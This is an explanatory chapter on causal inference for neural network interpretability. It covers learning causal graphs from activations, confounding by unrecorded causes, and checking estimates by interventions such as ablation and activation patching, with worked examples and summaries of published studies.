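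## When the graph is inferred from activations or a cause is unrecorded

Every estimate so far has relied on a causal graph supplied in advance. Someone with the network's equations can read the arrows from them, but someone with only logged activations has to infer the arrows from the same data used for the estimate. Researchers who study sparse autoencoder features often also infer arrows from activations. A layer can have tens of thousands of features, and the exact formulas linking them to the next layer give nearly every pair an arrow, so they look for a smaller graph that keeps the important arrows.

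### Inferring arrows from independence tests

The rules of d-separation turn a graph into a list of independences, and constraint-based algorithms do the reverse, using independences in the data to infer a graph. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) describes a classic one, the PC algorithm. It begins with a line between every pair of variables. It then deletes the line between any two variables that a statistical test finds independent, either with nothing held fixed or with some set of other variables held fixed. In the small network it would delete the line between A and M, because A gives no further information about M once X is fixed.

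The algorithm then turns lines into arrows where it can, mainly by finding colliders. A and D are independent but become dependent when we fix S, so both arrows must point into S. Other lines stay undirected because several graphs imply the same independences. For example, X → M → Y, X ← M ← Y and X ← M → Y all imply that X and Y are independent given M, and we can't tell them apart by collecting more data.

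This procedure assumes that no recorded variables share an unrecorded common cause. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph. An exact cancellation violates faithfulness. If Y were M − 0.8H, the covariance of X and Y would be 1.2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, although raising X by 1 would still raise Y by 0.4. The algorithm would treat M as a collider and draw X → M ← Y, a graph in which X has no effect on Y. Weights are unlikely to cancel exactly, but with limited data a near-cancellation can cause the same error.

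### How deterministic neurons mislead the tests

Neural networks also break faithfulness when some activations exactly determine others, even without unlucky weights. The arrow A → S is real because S = A + D. But X = A + C, so fixing X and C also fixes A. A constant is independent of everything, so A and S are independent given X and C. The graph doesn't imply this independence, because neither X nor C lies between A and S, but the PC algorithm would still delete the arrow.

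The algorithm would also delete the arrow from X to M, which matters most here. With X fixed, M is independent of A, C, S and H, so the algorithm correctly deletes the lines from those four neurons to M. Later it fixes A and C, which leaves X with no variation, so it deletes the line between X and M. M now has no connection to anything upstream except F, although its correlation with X is 0.57. Anyone who applied the backdoor criterion to this graph would conclude that changing X does nothing to Y.

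With real recordings the outcome is less predictable, because the test divides one rounding error by another and the answer may depend on the precision of the stored activations. A version of d-separation for deterministic systems treats a variable as fixed whenever the variables already fixed determine it. It correctly predicts the extra independences from a known graph, but it cannot recover arrows for which the data contain no evidence.

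Sani and colleagues assume that none of their recorded variables determine one another, and warn that most algorithms of this kind have trouble with variables that do. Coarse descriptions of the input, such as its topic, usually meet this condition, but a full set of neurons does not.

### Several graphs for the same recordings

The layer order determines the direction of every arrow, since an arrow can only run from an earlier neuron to a later one, but it doesn't determine which arrows exist. If the architecture allows skip connections, each of the following graphs respects the layer order and reproduces every recorded activation exactly.

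| Equation for M | Equation for Y | Effect of X on Y | A set that passes the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4X + F | M + H | 0.4 | H |
| 0.4A + 0.4C + F | M + H | 0 | M, H |
| 0.4X + F | M + X − A + D | 1.4 | A |

The first row is the true network. The second replaces X with A + C in the equation for M, and the third replaces H with X − A + D in the equation for Y. Adjusting the recordings for the set in any row gives exactly the effect in that row, so a researcher who started from the wrong graph would get an estimate that matched that graph. In the true graph, the sets in the second and third rows both fail the backdoor criterion.

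A spurious arrow cannot make an invalid adjustment set pass the backdoor criterion. Deleting an arrow cannot create a new path or give X a new descendant, so any set that passes with the spurious arrow also passes without it. Suppose the inferred graph wrongly contains X → H. H then appears to be a descendant of X, so {H} fails, but {C} still passes and still gives 0.4. As long as someone recorded C, the mistake only makes the estimate less precise.

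A missing arrow can make an invalid adjustment set look valid. If the graph omits a real arrow C → Y with a weight of 0.5, {H} passes the backdoor criterion, but adjusting for H gives a slope of 0.6.

### Regressing each neuron on the earlier ones

Testing every pair against many possible conditioning sets takes too long when there are thousands of variables. Instead, we can regress each neuron on all the earlier neurons at once. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, which pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. We can then draw an arrow to the neuron from each earlier neuron whose coefficient is not zero.

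Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use this idea to find circuits, which are small subgraphs of a model's components that produce a particular behaviour. Their method, CircuitLasso, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and record the activations at chosen locations, such as the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. Average each activation over the tokens of the prompt.
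2. Put the locations in the order in which the model computes them.
3. Regress each component on all components at earlier locations, with the lasso penalty.

If V is the table of activations and B the matrix of coefficients, the method minimizes

‖V − BᵀV‖² + λ‖B‖₁,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and B may contain nonzero entries only from earlier locations to later ones. Because the order is known, the problem splits into separate regressions, and nobody has to search for a graph without cycles. The method needs one forward pass per prompt, no gradients and no interventions.

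To treat B as a causal model, we would need to assume that no common cause is missing, that the relationships are linear, and that each equation has independent noise. The usual identification theorems also place conditions on the noise, for example that it is not normally distributed. Yin and colleagues state that all three assumptions hold only approximately in a transformer. They present the regression as a surrogate for the model's computation, "not as a strict SEM" (structural equation model), and warn against reading its coefficients as exact causal effects. They aim to recover which components influence which others.

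Because the network is deterministic, the errors in these equations are whatever a straight line fails to fit, not random noise, and they can depend on the neurons in the regression. This can produce false arrows even when every neuron is recorded. For example, if P is a neuron with a standard normal distribution, Q = max(0, P), and R = Q², then P affects R only through Q. But a linear regression of R on P and Q gives P a coefficient of about −0.30, because P helps correct for the curve that the straight line in Q misses.

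The lasso's penalty on large coefficients also selects between graphs that the data cannot distinguish. For the neuron M in the small network, the absolute coefficients sum to 1.4 in the equation 0.4X + F and to 1.8 in 0.4A + 0.4C + F. With a small penalty, the lasso would select the first equation, which is correct here. It would also select the first equation if the second were true and X had no effect on anything, because the recordings would be identical.

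### CircuitLasso on networks with known circuits

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Yin and colleagues used its 16 main synthetic cases and one realistic task, indirect object identification, to compare CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP). In indirect object identification, a model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. EAP uses gradients to approximate how the output would change if one arrow carried an activation from an altered prompt. A refined version, EAP-ig, averages gradients at several points between the original and altered activations.

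The measure of accuracy is structural Hamming distance, which here counts the arrows a method missed plus those it wrongly added. Lower is better.

| Method | Structural error, all 17 tasks | Seconds per task | Spurious arrows, 16 cases | Missed arrows, 16 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 | 0.44 | 1.90 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | about 60 | – | – |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 | 0.85 | 2.23 |
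| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 | 0.54 | 1.65 |

The linear version was three times as fast as EAP-ig and about as accurate. The two had the same error on 11 of the 16 synthetic cases and differed by at most one arrow on the rest. The averages imply that both had an error of about 16 arrows on the indirect-object task, the only realistic one. EAP, the simplest of the interventional methods, did best on that task, with an error of about 12 arrows.

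None of the methods is very accurate, so similar accuracy is a modest achievement. The true circuits in the synthetic cases have between two and eight arrows, with an average of 3.31. A method that drew no arrows would therefore have an average error of 3.31, compared with 2.35 for linear CircuitLasso, 2.19 for EAP-ig and 3.08 for EAP. CircuitLasso found about 43 per cent of the true arrows, and in four cases it found none.

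Missed arrows made up 81 per cent of its errors, and for the backdoor criterion these are worse than spurious ones. Yin and colleagues regard spurious arrows as generally more of a problem in practice, which may be true for someone who wants a short, readable account of a circuit. They also describe the graph as conservative because the penalty removes weak dependencies whatever their source, but it does not remove strong ones. If nobody recorded C, D or H in the small network, a regression of Y on X and M would give X a direct coefficient of 0.5, which is entirely spurious and larger than X's true total effect.

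CircuitLasso's speed advantage also has limits, because its running time grows with the square of the number of locations studied, while EAP-ig's depends mostly on the size of the model and the length of the prompts. The paper proves that CircuitLasso is faster only when the prompts are long enough relative to the number of locations.

### Direct effects and earlier common causes

Even a perfect regression of Y on all earlier neurons would give only the direct effect of X on Y, and we want the total effect. In the small network, this regression gives Y = M + H. The coefficient for X is zero, which is the correct direct effect because no arrow runs from X to Y. To get the total effect of 0.4 from such regressions, we have to multiply the coefficients along X → M → Y. In a larger linear network, we would have to do this for every directed path from X to Y and add the products.

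Multiplying the coefficients along a path compounds small errors in them. The lasso penalty shrinks coefficients towards zero, so if each coefficient were 10 per cent too small, the product along a path of five arrows would be 41 per cent too small. If the regression missed one arrow, that path would contribute nothing to the estimate. It is safer to use the regression only to propose a graph, then choose an adjustment set and estimate the total effect separately.

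The full regression would be too large for sparse autoencoder features, so CircuitLasso takes two locations at a time. It regresses the features at the later location on those at the earlier one and ignores everything before that. A neuron before both locations remains an unadjusted common cause if it can affect the later location by a route that bypasses the earlier one. The same-layer adjustment in the small network failed in this way when C also fed Y directly, giving 0.65 instead of 0.4.

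The main study of features used the outputs of consecutive transformer blocks. This is a better choice than most because each output is the residual stream itself, so every path from earlier causes passes through it. If the features captured the whole stream at every token position, holding them fixed would block all of these paths. But the autoencoder misses part of the stream, and the method averages each feature over the tokens of a sentence, so some confounding remains.

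Yin and colleagues found an example of this in GPT-2 small. They recorded 32,768 features per layer on 8,551 English sentences. The resulting circuit contained an arrow from a feature for hunger and thirst in the second-to-last layer to a final-layer feature for words ending in "-self". They call the link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. One sentence in the data is "He said that himself was hungry." If so, the input sentence is a common cause of both features. There are also nearly four times as many features as sentences, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, and the choice among them depends only on the penalty.

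Other tests in the paper give stronger support for the usefulness of the selected features than for the arrows between them. Ablating features in the original model gave results similar to those of SHIFT, an intervention-based method. But Yin and colleagues tested the arrows by setting coefficients to zero in the linear surrogate, which cannot show whether the model itself uses those connections. In another experiment, they removed gender-related features from a classifier that predicted people's professions from Gemma-2-9B's activations. After retraining, the classifier was 96.9 per cent accurate, compared with 96.0 per cent for SHIFT, and the process took 125 seconds instead of 1,056. This experiment used features from a single layer, so it involved no arrows between them.

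### Noisy stand-ins for an unrecorded cause

A common cause may be missing from the dataset because the logs cover only some layers, because an autoencoder failed to capture it, or because Y is an outcome in the world and the cause lies outside the network. The dataset often includes a measurement of something close to the cause, but adjusting for that proxy usually helps less than one might expect.

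Suppose nobody recorded C, but we have a copy of it with independent noise of variance 1. Half of the copy's variance comes from C and half is noise. Adjusting for the copy moves the slope only from 0.9 to 0.8, while the true effect is 0.4. The adjustment does so little because X already contains a lot of information about C. Once X is fixed, C has a variance of only 0.25. The copy's noise has four times that variance, so the copy adds little information about C.

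The slope depends on how much of C's variance the stand-in explains:

| Share of C's variance explained | Slope of Y on X |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.55 |
| 99% | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

The average of several noisy copies of C can explain more of C's variance than a single copy does, if their noise is independent. The average of four such copies explains 80 per cent of the variance, and the average of a hundred explains 99 per cent.

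H is as noisy a measure of C as the single copy, since H = C + D and D also has variance 1. Yet adjusting for H removes all the bias, because H blocks every path from C to Y that doesn't go through X. D also affects Y through H, while the noise in the copy affects nothing. When a common cause is unmeasured, it is therefore better to look for a neuron that lies on all of its paths to Y outside X than for one that correlates with it strongly.

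This applies to sparse autoencoder features, which missed between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the study by Marks and colleagues. If the features missed 15 per cent of the variance in C, and the missing part were uncorrelated with the rest, adjusting for them would give a slope of 0.61 and leave about two-fifths of the bias. If they missed 1 per cent, about 4 per cent of the bias would remain. But those percentages are for whole activation vectors. A feature dictionary may capture one common cause almost perfectly and miss a rare one entirely, and the average error does not show which causes it missed.

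Adding the error term to the adjustment set would account for what the features miss. But the features and the error term together reproduce the stream exactly, so they often determine X, which leaves no overlap.

### How strong an unrecorded cause would have to be

Even if we can't measure an unrecorded cause, we can calculate how strong it would have to be to account for an entire estimate. Omitted-variable bias is the cause's effect on Y multiplied by the slope from regressing the cause on X, with the adjustment set held fixed in both. If this bias equals the estimate, the true effect could be zero.

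In the topic example from the last section, after adjusting for politics, Y was 10 percentage points more likely to fire when X fired than when it didn't. Suppose an unrecorded second topic raised Y's chance of firing by 40 percentage points. That topic would explain the whole difference if it were 25 percentage points more common when X fired, in both political and non-political texts. A researcher can then ask whether such a topic is plausible.

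For continuous activations it is easier to work with shares of variance. Let p be the share of X's remaining variance that the unrecorded cause explains once we have adjusted for Z. Let q be the share of Y's remaining variance that it explains once we have adjusted for X and Z. The same formula then becomes

bias² = [qp / (1 − p)] × Var(Y | X, Z) / Var(X | Z).

In the small network with Z = {H}, the two variances are 1 and 1.875. The bias equals the estimate of 0.4 only when q = 0.3(1 − p)/p.

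| Share of X's remaining variance explained | Share of Y's remaining variance needed |
|---|---|
| 23% | 100% |
| 42% | 42% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

In a transformer, the last row is more worrying, because the weighted sum of inputs that feeds X explains all of X's variance and also reaches later blocks through the residual stream. If the adjustment set doesn't block those routes, even a very small influence of that sum on Y is enough to produce the whole estimate. In most fields the estimate would look fairly safe, because an unrecorded cause that explained 42 per cent of the remaining variance in both variables would be hard to overlook.

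A perfect fit does not protect against this. The regression of Y on X, F and H has zero error, but the second graph in the earlier table fits equally well. In that graph, X has no effect on Y, because A and C produce all of the effect that the regression attributes to X.

### Graphs that allow for unrecorded causes

Some algorithms for learning graphs don't assume that every common cause is recorded. The best known is FCI, which Sani and colleagues use to explain the outputs of image classifiers. Like the PC algorithm, it starts with every pair of variables connected and deletes lines after independence tests, but its final graph can contain several kinds of connection. An arrow P → Q means that P causes Q. A double-headed arrow P ↔ Q again stands for an unrecorded common cause, and here it also means that neither variable causes the other. A small circle at the end of a line means that the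 data don't determine whether that end has an arrowhead.

Tests on recorded variables can reveal an unrecorded one, as they do for S and H, whose correlation is 0.75 partly because D feeds both. Suppose we recorded only A, C, S and H. A is independent of H once we fix C, but becomes dependent on it if we also fix S. S must therefore be a collider between A and H, which rules out S as a cause of H. Similarly, C is independent of S once we fix A, but becomes dependent on it if we also fix H, which rules out H as a cause of S. FCI would draw S ↔ H, where the double-headed arrow stands for D. If we also recorded X, FCI would delete the line between A and S because X is exactly A + C, and this reasoning would no longer work.

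Sani and colleagues tested the approach on simulated images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. They built a classifier whose output depended only on the two kinds of bar. Triangles were more common in images with horizontal bars, so triangles correlated with the output without affecting it. They then left horizontal bars out of the recorded features, making the bars an unrecorded common cause of triangles and the output. FCI correctly connected triangles to the output with a double-headed arrow and marked vertical bars as a possible cause. A method that ranked features by their association with the output would have counted triangles as important.

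They also applied FCI to two classifiers trained on real images, repeating the analysis on resampled data to see which connections were stable. For a bird classifier with 26 recorded attributes, the most stable possible causes included wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For a pneumonia classifier with seven findings from radiology reports, the most stable were atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion. These results are sensible, but plain correlation would probably give sensible results too, and nobody knows the true graph in either case. The X-ray analysis used only 240 images.

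FCI still assumes faithfulness. When the data cannot rule out confounding, it leaves the circle in place, and Sani and colleagues acknowledge that the result may then support few positive conclusions.

### Evidence from recordings of brains

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem for longer. They usually cannot see the wiring of a living circuit, so they infer connections by fitting statistical models to recorded activity. An experiment typically records only a small fraction of the neurons.

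Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018) showed in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* that the measured connection from one neuron to another is approximately the true connection plus a correction for every directed path between them through unrecorded neurons. They then simulated networks of 1,000 neurons in which one in five possible connections existed, and varied the number of recorded neurons from 10 to 999.

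The size of the distortion depended on how connection strengths scaled with the size of the network. When strengths were proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of neurons, the unrecorded neurons made almost no difference. When strengths were proportional to 1/√N, which fits experiments on cultured neural tissue better, the typical error reached about 50 per cent of the typical true strength. For the simplest type of network, an approximation that counts only short paths gives the relative error as

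g√(1 − f) × [1 + 1.5g²(1 − f)],

where f is the fraction of neurons recorded and g measures the strength of the connections. At the strongest setting in the simulations g was about 0.37. The formula then gives an error of 44 per cent when 1 per cent of the neurons are recorded, and it is still 29 per cent when half are. The number of recorded neurons does not appear in it, so recording more neurons helps only if they make up a larger share of the network.

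In one simulation with three recorded neurons, connections appeared between neurons that had none, and a purely excitatory connection seemed to excite its target at first and then inhibit it. Brinkman and colleagues also built two circuits, one with three neurons and one with four, that gave nearly identical measurements of the interaction between the same recorded pair, so nobody could tell from that pair alone which circuit produced them.

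These distortions matter less for our question than for mapping a circuit, because the extra paths run from the first neuron to the second and so are part of how much changing one changes the other. If we did not record M in the small network, we would draw an arrow X → Y with a strength of 0.4. The arrow would misdescribe the wiring but give the right total effect. Unrecorded common causes are a greater danger to an estimate of the total effect, and this analysis does not cover them. It also assumes the experimenter can measure the apparent connections without error.

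Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed that even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every cell tend to infer connections between neurons that are highly correlated but unconnected. Their test case was a simulated ring of neurons in which one parameter sets the strength of the connections (Medical Xpress, *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits*, 2020). The false connections appear when the statistical model doesn't match how the neurons behave. The effect of P on R in the regression above is the same kind of error.

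The problem gets worse as connections get stronger, because strongly connected neurons are more correlated, so a slightly wrong model has more correlation to account for. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* reports a similar pattern for unrecorded activity, with larger errors in estimated connections when neurons are more strongly coupled.

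Brain circuits contain loops, which let one neuron's activity return to it and spread correlations widely. This makes the graph harder to infer in a brain than in a feedforward network, where the known order of the neurons rules out half of the possible arrows. But biological neurons are also noisy, which makes inference easier by giving each neuron some variation of its own, which an artificial neuron lacks. Das and Fiete's finding should therefore make us doubt any graph learned from activations alone, even when the recordings are complete.

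The researchers propose disturbing the circuit. A simple input that suppresses activity would push the neurons far from their usual state, which might reduce the bias because their activity would follow the usual correlations less closely. According to Medical Xpress, the researchers argue that such data may be more useful than sophisticated algorithms applied to an undisturbed circuit.

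## Checking the estimate by intervening on the neurons

Disturbing a circuit in a living brain is difficult, but anyone who can run an artificial network can overwrite X, let the later neurons respond and see how Y changes. Every backdoor path begins with an arrow into X. Overwriting X cuts those arrows and so removes every backdoor path, including any that run through a cause nobody recorded or thought of, so we don't need an adjustment set.

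If we run the network twice on the same input, setting X to a different value each time, everything upstream of X is identical in both runs. Only X's descendants can differ, so any change in Y comes from X.

### Running the check

1. Choose two or more values that X often takes in the recordings. In the small network X has a standard deviation of about 1.7, so −2, 0 and 2 are all ordinary values.
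2. Run the network on one input, overwrite X with the first value as soon as the network has computed it, and let every later neuron respond.
3. Do the same for the other values, and for all the inputs behind the adjusted estimate.
4. Average Y over the inputs at each value of X, and divide the change in the average by the change in X.
5. Compare the result with the adjusted estimate over the same range of X.

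Three inputs are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Input (A, C, D, F) | Recorded X | Recorded Y | Y with X = −2 | Y with X = 0 | Y with X = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| −1, 0, −1, 1 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0, −2, 0, 1 | −2 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Average | −0.33 | −0.13 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Regressing the recorded Y on the recorded X gives a slope of 0.86, close to the 0.9 we would get from a large dataset. In the runs where we force X to a set value, the average of Y rises by 0.8 when X rises by 2, so the effect is exactly 0.4. With 10,000 inputs, the estimate adjusted for H has a standard error of about 0.007, so an estimate of 0.41 would agree with the intervention and one of 0.45 would not.

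In a nonlinear network, the response varies across inputs, so its average has sampling error too. If the response per unit of X had a standard deviation of 1 across inputs, averaging over 1,000 inputs would give a standard error of about 0.03.

We should first overwrite X with its own recorded value to test the code. If Y changes at all, the code has a bug. In a transformer, we also have to overwrite X only at the token position used for the adjusted estimate, because overwriting it at every position measures a different effect.

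A value of X can be common overall but unusual for a particular input. On inputs with H = 3, X has an average of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1.37, so setting it to −2 puts it about three standard deviations below that average. We can avoid this by setting X to 1.37 above and below its average for each input's H. This gives the effect on Y of an ordinary-sized change in X, which here is still 0.4 per unit, but it no longer gives the average of Y at one fixed value of X.

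Researchers who have screened thousands of neuron pairs by adjustment will want to check the interesting ones by intervention. They should also check a random sample of the rest, because testing only the interesting pairs can expose false alarms but not missed effects.

### Zeroing, mean replacement, resampling and patching

Interpretability researchers rarely set a neuron to a series of chosen values. They usually replace its activation in one of four ways:

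| Method | What replaces X | Change in Y on one input |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | −0.4X |
| Mean replacement | the average of X over the dataset | 0.4 × (average − X) |
| Resampling | X from a randomly chosen input | 0.4 × (that value − X) |
| Activation patching | X from a deliberately chosen partner input | 0.4 × (that value − X) |

All four measure a total effect if we let the later neurons respond. If we held the later neurons at their original values, we would measure the direct effect instead, which is zero in the small network.

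Zeroing a neuron shows what happens when it is inactive. Zero is a natural value for a neuron that is inactive on most inputs, but a neuron whose activations cluster around 5 may never take that value. Averaging the changes in Y can also hide the effect. In our example, X has mean zero, so zeroing it raises Y on some inputs and lowers it on others, and the average change is zero. We therefore have to relate each change in Y to the change we made in X.

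Mean replacement keeps the neuron's mean activation and removes only its variation. Resampling keeps the neuron's distribution but breaks its connection to the input, which makes the intervention a randomized experiment. After resampling, X is independent of C, so the slope of Y on the new X is 0.4 without any adjustment. With 10,000 inputs, the slope's standard error is 0.01, or zero if we compare the change in Y on each input with the change in X.

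Activation patching shows how much of the difference in Y between two inputs passes through X. Suppose two inputs both have A = 1 and D = F = 0, but C = 1 in the first and C = 0 in the second. Y is 1.8 on the first input and 0.4 on the second, a difference of 1.4. If we copy the value of X from the second input into the run on the first, Y falls by 0.4 to 1.4. X therefore carries 0.4 of the difference, and the other 1.0 goes through H.

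In a nonlinear network, these methods can give different results because they move X by different amounts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts them on a single scale for pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. A dose of 1 leaves a neuron's value unchanged, −1 replaces it with the value from the partner prompt, and 0 sets it halfway between the two.

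Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zeroing it on the true statement is a dose of −2, which reverses the difference and overshoots. Zeroing it on the false statement is a dose of +2, which doubles the difference. Averaging the results of zeroing across both statements would therefore mix two opposite interventions.

### When the adjusted estimate and the intervention disagree

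The easiest explanation to check is that the two numbers measure different effects. A researcher who adjusted for M, or froze M during the intervention, has estimated a direct effect and will get zero. The result also depends on the range over which X is moved. In the earlier example where Y = max(0, X − 8), moving X from 0 to 10 reproduces the regression slope of 0.2, but moving it from 0 to 4 has no effect on Y.

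If the questions match, the graph may be wrong. For instance, if it omits a direct arrow from C to Y with a weight of 0.5, adjusting for H gives 0.6, as in the last section, while the intervention still gives 0.4. We can test for the missing arrow by raising C by 1 while holding X and H at their recorded values. Y would stay the same if C affected it only through X and H, but it rises by 0.5. This test is useful for any graph inferred from activations, for example with a lasso regression.

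We can usually detect poor overlap before we intervene, because the standard error is large or the estimates change when we switch method. Sometimes the researcher has hidden it by dropping the inputs that had no match. In the earlier example, X always fires on legal texts. Suppose these texts make up a tenth of the dataset, and X's effect is 0.5 on them and 0.1 on the others. The adjusted estimate has to exclude the legal texts, so it is 0.1, while an intervention on all texts gives 0.14. Intervening on only the non-legal texts also gives 0.1, so neither calculation was wrong.

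To check whether the mismatch comes from fitting a straight line, we can set X to about ten values across its natural range and plot the average of Y at each value alongside the adjusted fit. If the two differ mainly where the curve bends, a more flexible regression should help.

If the estimate and the intervention disagree, unnatural values are the only explanation that gives us reason to doubt the intervention. They are a likely cause if the disagreement grows as we push X further from its usual value for each input and disappears when we make small changes. We still measure correctly what the network does with those values, but this may tell us little about how the network processes real inputs.

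Agreement on only one pair of neurons is limited evidence that the graph is right, because errors along several open backdoor paths can cancel, as they did earlier when adjusting for S gave exactly 0.4. Coincidence is much less plausible if the same graph gives correct estimates for many pairs.

### CRAFT and its latent cause

Some researchers begin with the backdoor problem and go straight to intervention. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied two failures in medical vision-language models, which answer questions about an image such as a chest X-ray. In one, a misleading sentence overrides a correct reading of the image. In the other, the model gives a definite answer even though a mask covers the part of the image it needs.

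Their causal graph contains a latent cause, such as overlapping words, visual ambiguity or coupling between image and text, that affects both the model's internal activations and its answer. This cause would open a backdoor path from each attention head to the output, so a head could correlate with wrong answers without causing them. They argue that no adjustment set can satisfy the backdoor criterion because the latent cause can't be measured.

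For the misleading sentences, they searched for the responsible heads in two stages:

1. They ran the model on the same image and question with and without the misleading sentence. They then repeated the run with the sentence, replacing one layer's output with its output from the run without it. A layer scored highly if this brought the model's preference between the wrong and right answers back towards normal.
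2. Within the high-scoring layers, they scaled one head's output to almost zero at a time. They kept heads whose removal weakened the wrong answer a lot and did little damage to accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Replacing activations with clean ones therefore only scores layers, and the main results come from switching off the selected heads. On a radiology dataset called VQA-RAD, with the misleading sentence placed before the question, switching off six selected heads of the 1,152 in Hulu-Med 4B reduced the share of answers that followed the sentence from 44.6 to 14.4 per cent. Switching off six random heads only reduced it to 40.8 per cent. Switching off the selected heads reduced the share in all 30 combinations of five models, two datasets and three positions for the sentence, and the largest fall was from 87.7 to 46.3 per cent.

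For masked images, they found a different set of heads by weakening whole layers and then individual heads. Switching off six of these heads in Hulu-Med 4B raised the share of "unknown" answers on the SLAKE dataset from 37.9 to 65.2 per cent. Switching off random heads raised it to 45.5 per cent.

The first intervention lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 100 to 96.4 per cent, a drop the abstract describes as negligible. Intervening on the second set of heads lowered it to 90.7 per cent. Intervening on random heads lowered accuracy slightly more in both cases. These losses matter in a medical system, even if the selected heads are clearly better targets than random ones.

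Zhu and colleagues' method is an intervention rather than an adjustment, although they describe it as blocking backdoor paths. It overwrites activations, which cuts the arrows into them, so the result doesn't depend on what the latent cause is or whether there is one. Their proof also shows that any fixed replacement value would cut the arrows equally well. The clean run is therefore a sensible source of natural values, but the confounding would be removed without it. They call the resulting quantity a controlled direct effect, but it is a total effect in the terms used here because the later layers are free to respond.

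It is hard to see how their latent cause could exist inside the network. They define it as unobserved noise that enters every layer's equation. But the forward pass is deterministic, so the same image and text always give the same activations, apart from rounding. Overlapping words and visual ambiguity are properties of the input, and coupling between image and text is part of the network's computation. Even in their model, the equation for the output contains only the last layer's activations, so the latent cause has no direct arrow to the output. Their proof also assumes that, for a given image and question, the latent cause varies only with the presence of the misleading sentence, which would make it a function of the recorded text.

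Earlier activations still confound the relationship between a head and the output because they affect both, just as C affects both X and Y. We can record all of these activations, but adjusting for them would require holding the residual stream fixed, and the residual stream determines what the head does, as it did for a neuron in an MLP block. Intervention is a good choice here because the head can't vary while the residual stream is fixed, which leaves adjustment with no overlap.

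### What an intervention can leave open

An intervention can correct a convincing explanation drawn from recordings. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied models that work through a problem in hidden states instead of written words. In one of these models, Coconut, the hidden states on graph problems show a pattern that other researchers had interpreted as a systematic search. Removing those states lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, though on arithmetic problems it lowered accuracy from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent. The search-like pattern also appeared in a control model that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce it.

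Intervening on X shows how much Y changes on these inputs when we set X to these values. But people often want to know how much X contributes to Y when nobody interferes, or whether X produces Y through its usual pathway, and the result can be misleading on both questions.

### Compensation by later components

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport a person plays. They ablated each layer by replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts. They measured how much every layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's original top answer before and after the ablation.

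"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that when one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some late MLP layers, which had been lowering the score of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. Both responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The model responded this way even though it had trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training and had earlier been proposed as the cause.

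As we saw when choosing the nodes of the graph, the total effect includes compensation, so a small total effect doesn't show that X is unimportant in the undisturbed network.

The adjusted estimate should agree with the ablation if the backup component always responds in proportion to X, because the recordings then already include its compensation. If the component switches on only when X takes an unnatural value, the recordings don't include that effect, and even a perfect adjusted estimate will disagree with the ablation.

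Ahmad and colleagues argue for the second explanation. Suppose we add a neuron J = −0.3X to the small network, and J feeds Y with a weight of 1. The total effect of X falls from 0.4 to 0.1. On an input with X = 2, M receives 0.8 from X and J subtracts 0.6. If we zero X, J still follows the same rule, so its contribution rises from −0.6 to 0. Someone who looked only at the ablation could mistake this rise for a repair triggered by the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit like J a counterweight. A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, so they used several doses.

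They tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of true and false statements. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried between 52.7 and 56.6 per cent of the total effect on the model's verdict. They set these neurons to different doses, and at each dose they measured a later unit's contribution by giving it the value it would have on the partner statement. They then fitted

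contribution = constant + γ × dose,

where a negative γ marks a counterweight. Of 81 later units that the core could reach, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. One in Gemma 2 9B contributed −2.1 to the correct verdict in the undisturbed model, and its contribution rose to +3.9 as they weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. The slopes were also larger for units whose weights aligned more closely with the core's output (rank correlation 0.73), which suggests that the coupling is built into the network.

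This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these units, at least within the natural range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rule out other smooth curves, because the test doses lay between the fitted ones. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off. The researchers chose the units by the words their weights promote or suppress, so 52 out of 68 isn't an estimate of how common counterweights are in general. In GPT-2 Small, on the task of naming who receives an object, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

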